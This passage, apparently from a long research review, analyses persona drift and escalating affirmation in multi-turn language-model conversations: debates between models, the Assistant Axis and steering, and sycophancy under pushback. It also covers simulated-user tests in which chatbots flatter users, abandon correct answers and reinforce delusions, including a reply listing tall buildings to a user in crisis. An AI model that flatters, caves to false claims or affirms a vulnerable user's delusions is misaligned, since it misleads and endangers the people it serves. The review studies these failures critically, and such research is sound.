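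Other experiments support the more modest conclusion that whether a text settles depends on the set-up. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that under repeated rephrasing and round-trip translation, some texts ended in a small set of recurring sentences while others kept producing new ones, depending partly on the temperature and the starting sentence. The result also depends on what researchers measure. In the chains of rewrites described in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), toxicity was drawn towards particular levels more strongly than length was.

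### Debates between different models

A conversation differs from these loops because its history stays in the context and the partner may be a different model. Ko and Geiping studied how the partner affects a conversation. Their seven models were Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Google's Gemini Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron. The models debated 20 controversial topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO, for 20 turns each. The instructions placed them in a "vibrant online discussion forum" and gave the two sides opposing beliefs about the proposition. Each model debated a copy of itself in self-conversations and other models in *mixed conversations*.

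Ko and Geiping used topic-adjusted *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each mark a point in a 384-dimensional space. This let them measure how far a model's endpoint moved when its partner changed. Embeddings describe only the text, unlike the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, which measures activity inside the model.

For a given topic, let s_A be the point where model A ends when it talks to a copy of itself, and m_A the point where it ends when it talks to model B. Define s_B and m_B in the same way, and let v be the arrow from s_A to s_B. Then

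partnerward pull of A = (m_A − s_A) · v / |v|²

pair contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

dominance of A over B = pull of B − pull of A

off-axis drift of A = |m_A − s_A − (pull of A) × v| / |v|

Pull is the distance A moves from its own endpoint towards B's, as a fraction of the gap between the endpoints. Contraction is the fraction of the gap between the two models that disappears when they talk. Dominance is positive if B moves further towards A than A moves towards B. Off-axis drift is the sideways movement, as a fraction of the original gap.

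Suppose A's self-conversations end at 0 on a line and B's end at 10, and the mixed conversation ends with A at 3 and B at 6. A's pull is 0.3 and B's is 0.4, so A's dominance is 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70%. Now suppose both mixed endpoints also lie 8 units to the same side of the line. The pulls and the contraction don't change, but each model's off-axis drift is 0.8. If the endpoints lie 8 units to opposite sides instead, the models end up 16.3 apart and the contraction is −63%, even though each has moved towards the other along the line.

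### How far the models moved

Across 17 pairings, the mean contraction was 23.6%. The lowest was −1.3%, for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended about as far apart as they would have with copies of themselves. The highest was 68.0%, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.665. However, GPT-4.1 nano was paired only with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would move as far towards Claude or Grok.

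Claude Haiku also had positive dominance over all five of its partners, with the largest lead (0.538) over Nemotron. Its lead over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.042, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 20 topics. Ko and Geiping calculated these figures by measuring the movement for each topic and then averaging. When they averaged the endpoints over topics first, the mean contraction rose to 44.0% and the direction of dominance reversed in seven of the 17 pairings. The topic-by-topic figures are better because averaging first cancels out much of the sideways movement.

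This sideways movement, or off-axis drift, averaged from 0.734 to 0.888 and exceeded the pull for every model, which is why the contraction is so modest. The average pull was a little under 0.5, so two models that stayed on the line between their endpoints would have closed about 90% of the gap.

Ordinary variation between topics explains most of the sideways movement, so most of it isn't evidence that the two models create something together that neither produces alone. Ko and Geiping took a model's self-conversation endpoint from a different topic and measured how far it lay from the same line. The average distance was 0.752, only slightly less than the 0.817 for the mixed conversations. Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 moved clearly further to the side than this baseline, and the other models didn't.

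The pull has to be compared with a baseline, because it can be positive even when the partner has no effect. Suppose that B always ends at (10, 0), and that A ends at (0, 5) or (0, −5) with equal probability, whoever it talks to. If A's two conversations end at the same point, the pull is 0. If they end at different points, the formula gives 0.4, because the move from either endpoint to the other is partly in B's direction. The average pull is therefore 0.2, even though B has no influence on A.

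One could measure this effect by repeating the self-conversations on the same topics and treating the second set as if it were mixed. The effect probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Gemini Flash has the least variable endpoints and so should have little spurious pull, yet its average of 0.540 was the third highest.

### Metacommentary and flattery

The clearest evidence that models influence their partners comes from what they wrote. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and *metacommentary* (comments on the conversation itself). In self-conversations, Claude Haiku had the highest average metacommentary score, 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.116. When other models debated Claude Haiku, their own metacommentary rose by an average of 0.151. No other partner raised it by more than 0.035. Gemini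 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini raised their partners' flattery by 0.116, 0.097 and 0.080 respectively.

In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, Claude Haiku's messages turned from the topic to whether the two sides had tested their consensus or only reinforced it. Gemini Flash's reply called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini exchanged thanks and praise until their messages contained hardly any argument.

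Some of this transfer comes simply from answering a partner, since a model asked about the conversation has to comment on it or ignore the question. Gemini Flash's reply also fits its habit of praising whatever its partner says. An experimenter could test whether Gemini Flash had adopted the trait by replacing Claude Haiku with a new partner partway through and checking whether Gemini Flash kept commenting on the conversation.

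The models also developed distinctive routines when talking to themselves. Nemotron repeated slogans word for word, and GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing one paragraph about responsible citizenship. Claude Opus, an eighth model that debated only copies of itself, ended one debate with lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here". This was much like the endings that Anthropic saw, although this time the model had a topic to debate.

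The debates tended to become friendlier whichever models were paired. On average, agreement rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the last three, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061 and hedging from 0.387 to 0.098.

### Opinions did not generally become more extreme

If each model simply amplified its existing leanings, its opinions should have become more extreme. To check this, Ko and Geiping gave each model a questionnaire after every turn, with the whole debate so far in its context. The model rated its agreement with six statements about the topic from 1 to 5.

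Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels. Grok 4.1 stayed relatively supportive of the propositions and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but neither kept moving towards the end of the scale. In mixed conversations with opposing sides assigned, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models mostly moved towards neutral, and GPT models told to oppose a proposition sometimes came to support it. Grok held an extreme position throughout.

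Mutual praise grew in some of the debates in which the models' stated positions became milder, so a conversation can escalate in tone without escalating in opinion. This may not hold when a person with a strong belief talks to a model, because a user who wants agreement pushes in one direction, whereas two models with opposing instructions give each other reasons to moderate. Grok also had little room to become more extreme on a scale that ends at 5.

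### Are there separate basins?

Ko and Geiping conclude that self-conversations settle in broad regions, each specific to one model. Part of their evidence is a separation score, which is the mean squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the first model's *spread* (the mean squared distance of its endpoints from their centre). The scores for the seven models and Claude Opus were all above 1, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08. They take this to mean that every model occupies a distinguishable region.

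Any two sets of points would pass this test. For sets P and Q,

mean squared distance between P and Q = spread of P + spread of Q + squared distance between their centres

Dividing the average squared distance between the two sets by the spread of P gives 1 plus two terms that can't be negative. Two identical sets score 2. For example, if both sets consist of the points −1 and 1, each has a spread of 1, and the four squared distances between them are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Half of the eight models score lower than two identical sets would.

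Two other measures from the same appendix are more useful. The *centroid score* replaces the first model's endpoints with their centre, which makes it exactly 1 lower than the separation score, so identical sets score 1. The *F-ratio* divides the variance between the models' centres by one model's spread. The last column of the table shows how the spread changed over the conversation, and a value below 1 means that debates on different topics moved closer together.

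| Model | Centroid score | F-ratio | Final spread ÷ spread at turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.08 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus | 0.84 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

Gemini Flash scores well on all three measures. The evidence for an attractor is weaker for Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o mini's centroid score is barely above that of identical sets. For the other five models, debates on different topics ended further apart than they began, which is hard to reconcile with a single attractor that draws in every topic.

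Six of the models have the same spread at turn 1, to four decimal places. This suggests that turn 1 is the opening message Ko and Geiping wrote, rather than anything the models produced. If so, the last column compares their text with the models' text, and part of the change may have happened in the first reply.

Low F-ratios don't prove that the regions overlap, either. Spread adds up over all 384 dimensions, while the distance between two centres lies along a single direction, so two sets can have no overlap and still have an F-ratio below 1. A better test would be to compute each model's centre from 15 of the topics and count how often the nearest centre correctly identifies the model on the other five.

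Ko and Geiping checked whether endpoints cluster by model or by topic, using a measure that runs from −1 to 1. They found weak clustering by model (0.066) and none by topic (−0.032). But they had already subtracted each topic's average, which removes most of any clustering by topic, so the comparison favours clustering by model. They calculated both scores on a two-dimensional map of the endpoints. All eight F-ratios exceed 5 on that map, but its two directions are those along which the self-conversations vary most, so it may make the models look more separate than they are.

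The models do have recognisable habits. Claude Haiku's metacommentary is nearly three times that of any other model, and the choice of map cannot explain the difference. Its metacommentary also grew, from an average of 0.065 in the first three turns of its debates to 0.476 in the last three. This growth is evidence of drift in a consistent direction, whereas a habit that appears on every topic could just be a constant bias present from the first reply. It is unclear whether the metacommentary would have levelled off.

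Some measurements suggest that the debates hadn't settled by turn 20. Vocabulary was still narrowing, and the conversations were still moving away from their original topic. Ko and Geiping also never disturbed a conversation temporarily to see whether it returned. Giving a model a different partner disturbs it for the whole debate, which shows how far the model can move but not whether it comes back. They could test this by pairing Gemini Flash with Claude Haiku for ten turns, then replacing Claude Haiku with a second copy of Gemini Flash and checking whether the conversation ends where Gemini Flash's self-conversations usually do.

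## Persona drift measured inside the model

Transcripts show that models drift but give little idea of why, so some researchers have looked at a model's internal activity during a conversation.

### Fading attention to the instructions

An early explanation for persona drift was that instructions lose their influence as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different *system prompts*, the instructions a developer places at the top of the context. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. The copies talked for eight rounds. To check each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B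 gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

When a language model predicts its next word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called *attention*. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on recent messages leaves less for the system prompt. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level within a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They proposed this *attention decay* as a cause of persona drift.

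The evidence shows only that persona drift and declining attention to the instructions occur together, and in models of different sizes. Artificially raising that attention made the 70B model follow the instructions better. Attention is therefore one way to influence the behaviour, but its decline may not have caused the drift.

Attention decay also doesn't explain why the model adopted its partner's instruction. The Bayesian account from earlier does, since every joyful message in the context is evidence for a joyful speaker. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) now lists attention decay as one contributor, alongside competing material in the context and possibly sycophancy. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues found drift in models that had no system prompt, and so no instructions to lose track of. These models drifted from the Assistant character that post-training had given them.

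### From 275 roles to one axis

While a model processes a word, it represents that word as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which each layer of the network updates. The activations define a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the *projection* of that point is how far it lies along a chosen direction. If the direction has length 1, the projection is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in the direction. For the activations (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For the activations (4, −3) and the same direction, it is 0.

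Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that weren't in character. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words in the remaining answers. This gave one *role vector* per role, or two if the model had played the role fully in some answers and only partly in others.

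They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then further directions that each capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. The leading direction was similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, were only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, they were much nearer the middle.

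This suggested a simpler definition, which doesn't depend on what the leading component happens to be in a given model:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of ordinary answers − mean of the fully played role vectors

The higher the projection on this axis, the more the activity resembles the default Assistant rather than the average of the other characters. The axis seems to come largely from pre-training. When the researchers added it to the activations of two models without post-training, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a spiritual purpose.

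Adding a direction to the activations in this way is called *steering*, and it shows that the axis affects behaviour. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Steering towards the Assistant made all three models less likely to answer harmful requests that included a role for them to play. *Activation capping*, a method for keeping a model near the Assistant during a conversation, is based on the same axis.

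When steered very far from the Assistant persona, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. This may help explain Claude's bliss conversations, if human-written text far from that persona tends to be mystical. But Lu and colleagues didn't test any Claude models, and Qwen often invented a human life story instead. The idea also can't explain why GPT-5.2 ends up writing procedures.

### Which conversations move a model

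To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user personas with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They averaged the activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

The models mostly stayed in the Assistant's range in coding and writing conversations, but moved far towards the other end in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Low projections followed messages such as emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience, and complaints that the model was still "hedging". High projections followed requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits.

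The published curves are smooth, but they average many conversations. Sudden switches at different turns would produce the same average, so the curves don't show that individual conversations drift gradually. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found both sudden switches and gradual drift in smaller models. With sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, they identified a state they call "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model acts out a character instead of answering from a distance. Strong emotion from a user sometimes triggered this state even when the model had no role to play. Gemma-3-4B entered it at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. The team also found that role-played characters keep many of the Assistant's features, so drift adds to the Assistant more than it replaces it.

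Longer coding sessions may be less safe than the averages suggest. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some with more than 2,000 user messages. The researchers copied the context at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model scored the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers compared this with the model's score after meaningless filler of the same length. With one long session as the context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler.

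Both results could be right, because Lu and colleagues measured models while they were coding, and Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. But the size of the shift is very uncertain. The main judge put it at 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 over all 57 sessions, but scores from judges in five model families differed even in direction. The scoring also counts it as drift when a model names a favourite language, which many developers wouldn't mind.

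The timing also suggests that a feedback loop did not produce this shift, which was already present a tenth of the way through a session and shrank slightly afterwards. Unrelated or shuffled sessions caused a similar shift. It looks like a quick reaction to a context full of real work. A new model may react more strongly than an old one, since in a September 2026 extension the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

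### Inertia, or a path that both parties lay

A conversation could drift in two ways. The model might have inertia, so that once it has moved away from the Assistant persona, it tends to stay away or move further. Or it might respond afresh to each message and drift only because the messages change.

Lu and colleagues tested how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position, measured as the projection of the reply that followed. They fitted a regression on embeddings of 15,000 user messages. R², the share of the variation that the regression accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position, but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

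That sounds like evidence against inertia, but the two figures fit either explanation. Replace the constant *b* in the one-line equation with u(t), the pull of the user's message at turn t, and add some random noise:

x(t) = a·x(t−1) + u(t) + noise

If *a* is 0, the model has no inertia. In that case, if the pulls of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, and the noise is such that the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, then it explains about 10% of the variation in the change in position. If *a* is 0.5, half of the previous position carries over, and a correlation of 0.75 between consecutive pulls gives the same two percentages. A user who discusses grief at one turn will probably discuss it at the next, so the latest message also contains information about the earlier ones. To test whether the model has inertia, the regression would have to include the model's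 previous position as well as the latest message.

In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a model does return to the Assistant's range after leaving it. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection fell well below that range. The projection dropped when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations it was back in the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But the user's questions brought the model back, and a model with no inertia would have responded to them in the same way. To show an attractor, models would have to return while the user's messages stayed neutral, and do so in many conversations.

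Even a model with no inertia could take part in a runaway conversation, because the user's messages respond to the model's. In another case study, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was not just matching patterns. Qwen hedged at first, and the user pushed harder. By the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen was telling them that they were "touching the edges of something real". Each reply gave the user a reason to go further, and the more extreme message then drew a more extreme reply. The exchange or the user can sustain this escalation even if the model does not. An experimenter could measure the user's contribution by comparing a user who responds to the model with one who follows a prewritten script.

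### Does the history trap the model?

Simhi and colleagues argue that conversations "geometrically trap" models. In the runs of questions described earlier, they held 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of three models and six question sets. For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that it would continue if present and the probability that it would stay absent if absent. The carry-over, *a*, is the sum of these two probabilities minus 1. On one set of harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time and an answer followed an answer 67% of the time, so *a* is 0.90 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.57.

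They also measured the angle between the average activations of replies with and without each behaviour. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more (rank correlation 0.78). They interpret this to mean that when the two states are far apart, the model's activations must change more to switch between them, so the behaviour persists.

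In their own control, shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but hardly changed the angles, so a wide gap alone is unlikely to explain why a model gets trapped.

They also ran the experiment that the regression leaves out, on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the question the same and varied only whether the previous reply had shown the behaviour. The same formula then gives an average *a* of about 0.10, compared with 0.31 in the main experiment. For the two sets of harmful requests, it gives 0.17 and 0.05, compared with nearly 0.6. This is one model, and a somewhat different selection of questions, but it suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from similar questions getting similar answers. The closed models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also showed little carry-over even with the questions in order: six of their eight values were 0.14 or lower. (These tests left out refusals.)

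The conversation history can do harm even when *a* is small at each turn, because *a* covers only whether the previous reply showed the behaviour. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), six models answered questions about videos over several turns, and removing their earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Wrong earlier replies also biased later answers. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models got about 60% of answers right over the first five turns but about 10% after turn 20. Their accuracy stayed high when a verified summary replaced the history. That comparison probably overstates the harm from the history, since the summary also gave the models correct information. Both experiments measured errors in tasks, where one mistake can spoil every later step, so drift in character may not build up in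 the same way.

### Roles that switch at every turn

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a model's internal state can change quickly. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separates true answers from false ones, then replayed conversations in which a chatbot claims to be conscious or to be a god. For questions on the topic of the conversation, true and false answers switched sides along this direction. For general science questions, the separation stayed much the same. Gemma's answers also changed. On questions about its own consciousness, the share that the researchers counted as correct fell from 86% to 36%.

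In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The representation swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, which strong inertia would have prevented. Scripts written by other models had about the same effect as a conversation Gemma had taken part in. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model represents whatever suits the role it is currently playing, and that its underlying knowledge probably hasn't changed. The representation moved much less when the same kind of material appeared as a story the user had asked for.

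This is also a problem for the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues built the axis from answers to single questions, then used it to measure the 15th turn of conversations about AI consciousness, the kind of conversation in which Lampinen and colleagues saw a direction change its meaning. The axis may be more robust than the truth direction, because steering along it changes behaviour in ways that fit its name. Building a second axis from replies late in long conversations would test whether it points the same way.

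### From position to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection goes with harmful behaviour as well as a change in style. In the first turn, a model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. Models that started near the Assistant's end very rarely gave harmful replies.

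At these correlations, position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of harm.

A system prompt also put the models in this test in position from the start, so the test doesn't show whether a model that drifts there over 15 turns of emotional conversation behaves the same way. In the case studies, some models did encourage a user's isolation or miss signs of a crisis, but Lu and colleagues selected those conversations as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

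### Stated beliefs before and after

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measures drift outside the model, through its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and about requests that some models refuse and others accept. A model chose between two opposing positions, spent ten rounds either debating another model or listening to one that tried to persuade it, and then chose again.

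| Model | Changed its answer after debate | Changed its answer after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The persuasion figures are for a partner that relied on facts and information. Some of these answers would probably have changed by chance without any conversation, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude was stable partly because it often refused the risky requests and then tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful.

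A model that is given a good argument about a moral dilemma arguably should reconsider its answer, and a person who did so would still be the same person. Changes in a model's answers after reading are harder to defend this way. Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures. In a smaller test with conservative texts, the researchers removed up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, and Grok's answers shifted almost as often as before. The general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than any specific argument in it.

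The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied an opinion. They varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated opinions changed early and then levelled off, while their tool choices kept shifting as the conversation got longer. Measuring only stated opinions would have missed this growing effect on the models' behaviour.

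## Tests of escalating affirmation with simulated users

Trying to talk volunteers into delusions would be unethical, so many researchers use a *simulated user*, usually a language model instructed to play a person with a growing false belief or an emotional need. The chatbot under test replies for perhaps 10 to 30 turns, and a third model, the judge, scores its replies for behaviors such as flattery, agreement with the delusion, and advice to seek help.

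A test shows a feedback loop only if the chatbot's replies get worse as the conversation goes on, and not just because the user's messages get more extreme. A chatbot that endorses every delusion equally from the first message to the last is dangerous and would score badly, but its replies don't get worse. Some researchers write all of the user's messages in advance, so the user never reacts to the chatbot and any feedback has to come through the chatbot's own earlier replies. Others let the simulated user improvise, so the user and chatbot can react to each other, but the instructions given to the simulated user then determine how suggestible it is.

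### Pushback on questions with known answers

The simplest tests can be scored without a judge. In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small models multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers up to seven times with prewritten messages. On difficult academic questions with ten options, Llama 3.1 8B answered 29% correctly after one message of negative feedback, 6% after three and 5% after seven. Under the same treatment, Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 77% to 30%.

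Accuracy clearly falls as the turns go on, but this can happen even if the model becomes no more likely to give in, because every challenge is another chance to do so. A model with a constant 10% chance of abandoning a correct answer at each challenge will have abandoned about half of its correct answers after seven challenges. Claude Haiku's results look somewhat like this. When its first answer was correct, it changed its answer at about 10% of the follow-ups, with little trend over the conversation. When its first answer was wrong, the rate rose to 50% by the fourth follow-up, though this may only mean that it was unsure to begin with.

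In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a model play a persistent but mistaken user who adapts to the replies for up to 25 turns. All seven tested models gave in more often in longer conversations, though this could again be because they had more chances to give in. They also gave in more often to the adaptive user than to messages written in advance, which suggests that the user's reactions themselves have an effect. However, this user never changes their mind, so the test measures persuasion rather than mutual escalation.

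Some of the models that gave in write out their reasoning before they reply. That reasoning often still contained the correct position, even when the reply agreed with the user.

### Prewritten descents into delusion

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 user messages each. The user begins lonely, curious or anxious, starts to see hidden patterns, becomes convinced of them, and finally asks for help with something harmful. In half the conversations the user states the delusion and the intention openly, and in the other half the user only hints at them. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from turn 4 onwards, giving 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for going along with it and 2 for endorsing or elaborating on it.

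The average score was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 1.34. The models did worse when the user only hinted (1.07) than when the user spoke openly (0.76). They suggested professional or social support in only 37% of the later turns, where it was most needed.

Au Yeung and colleagues show turn-by-turn scores only for the best and worst models. Claude Sonnet 4 started with lower scores, recommended help early and kept doing so. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still reinforcing delusions late in the conversation and rarely recommended help, including at the end. The difference looks more like Gemini being worse throughout than like a loop.

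One of Gemini's transcripts seems to escalate. At turn 2, when the user reports seeing repeated numbers everywhere, Gemini mentions confirmation bias alongside angel numbers. By turn 5, when the user calls the conversation a journey of discovery, it replies "Yes, yes! That's exactly it." At turn 11, after the user mentions needing a "higher perspective", it lists tall buildings in London with public access. But the user's messages also escalate, on a fixed schedule, so Gemini's growing enthusiasm could be a separate response to each one. The schedule also doesn't adjust for refusals, so in the last message the user thanks the chatbot for the information even if it refused to give any.

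A longer script gave quite different results. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one per day, to 15 models. The scripted user is isolated and short of sleep, and gradually becomes psychotic, with the AI as part of the delusion. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

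Eleven of the 15 models eventually left what the raters called naive engagement. Three Claude models from the 4.5 generation took three to six days, the two versions of GPT-5.1 took 7 and 14, and six others, including GPT-4o, took at least 21. This suggests that early agreement hadn't locked these models in, since they changed course even as the delusion grew. Claude Opus 4.1 switched almost overnight, on day 21. The other four, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models, stayed in naive engagement throughout, but they came to explain less and offer more emotional support and psychological interpretation. Each model had only one conversation, so these dates are rough.

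Even when a model recognised the problem, it didn't always respond safely. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, whereas the three Claude 4.5 models did so on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and Varadarajan, 2026) matched each delusional conversation with one in which the user was distressed but not delusional, a control that both of these tests lack. Six models detected the distress about equally often in both, but intervened up to 4.5 times less often when the user was delusional. The failures correlated with how far a model had accepted the user's premises by then, not with how much sympathy it had shown. This fits the Bayesian account, but the same correlation would appear if some models simply accept premises more readily than others at every turn.

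### When the simulated user can be led

Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) uses a simulated user who reacts to the tested model's replies. The Chinese open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. It is told to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to be the main instigator. A judge looks for four protective behaviours, such as pushback and referrals to help, and five risky ones, such as flattery and claims of consciousness. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a weighted average gives a safety score from 0 to 100.

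The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that when the benchmark launched in August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest, at 87, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored lowest, at 22.4. Those models are now old, and their scores shouldn't be compared with later ones because the benchmark has since moved from one judge model to three, as Manifold's *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench* describes. A single average over 20 turns also can't distinguish a model that gets worse from one that is bad throughout.

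*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated user and 14 of the opening messages, but tracked the replies turn by turn. It also compared the API, the connection that OpenAI provides for programmers, with ChatGPT, because most tests use the API but most people use the ChatGPT website or app. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, and two of them graded every reply. The table gives average scores per turn. A reply can contain several instances of a behaviour, each worth up to 3 points, so the scores have no fixed maximum.

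| Version | Harmful behaviours | Of which, reinforcing delusions | Protective behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 6.59 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 3.57 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 1.02 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 1.06 | 3.22 |

Through the API, GPT-4o reinforced delusions heavily from the start. In ChatGPT, it began at about the same level as GPT-5, became worse than GPT-5 in the second half of the conversation, and was about as bad as the API version after turn 15. Its referrals to outside help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's kept increasing until near the end. One grader noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for about five turns, then "switched and started to escalate rapidly".

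GPT-4o in ChatGPT is the clearest case in these tests of a chatbot that gets worse as a conversation goes on. The instructions to the simulated user can't fully explain this, because GPT-5 had the same user and mostly moved in the other direction. The two versions of GPT-4o also started at different levels and ended at the same one, which suggests that both may have been approaching an attractor. But each version had only 14 conversations, all of which stopped at turn 20, and nobody tested whether they would return to that level after being disturbed.

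In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) intervened in some conversations, mostly with Claude Haiku 5.5. One intervention was to tell the model at turn 4 to be honest. The model then pushed back, but it was affirming the delusion again a few turns after the simulated user returned to the original subject. When Luthra presented the same claims in isolation, the model criticised them correctly, so the conversation must have affected its responses.

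This may not be evidence of an attractor, because the simulated user may have caused the escalation. Luthra suspects, but hasn't tested, that the model's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction. Replacing those replies with "Acknowledged", as Li, Li and colleagues did for ordinary tasks, would test this directly.

### Distress that grows under criticism

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also tested whether a model's expressed distress builds up over a conversation. It first looked at the 1.7% of real conversations in which Claude had sounded negative. In 97% of these, Claude had failed at a task and the user had criticised it. Claude Opus 4.6 then played users based on these and other situations, with 30 conversations of each type.

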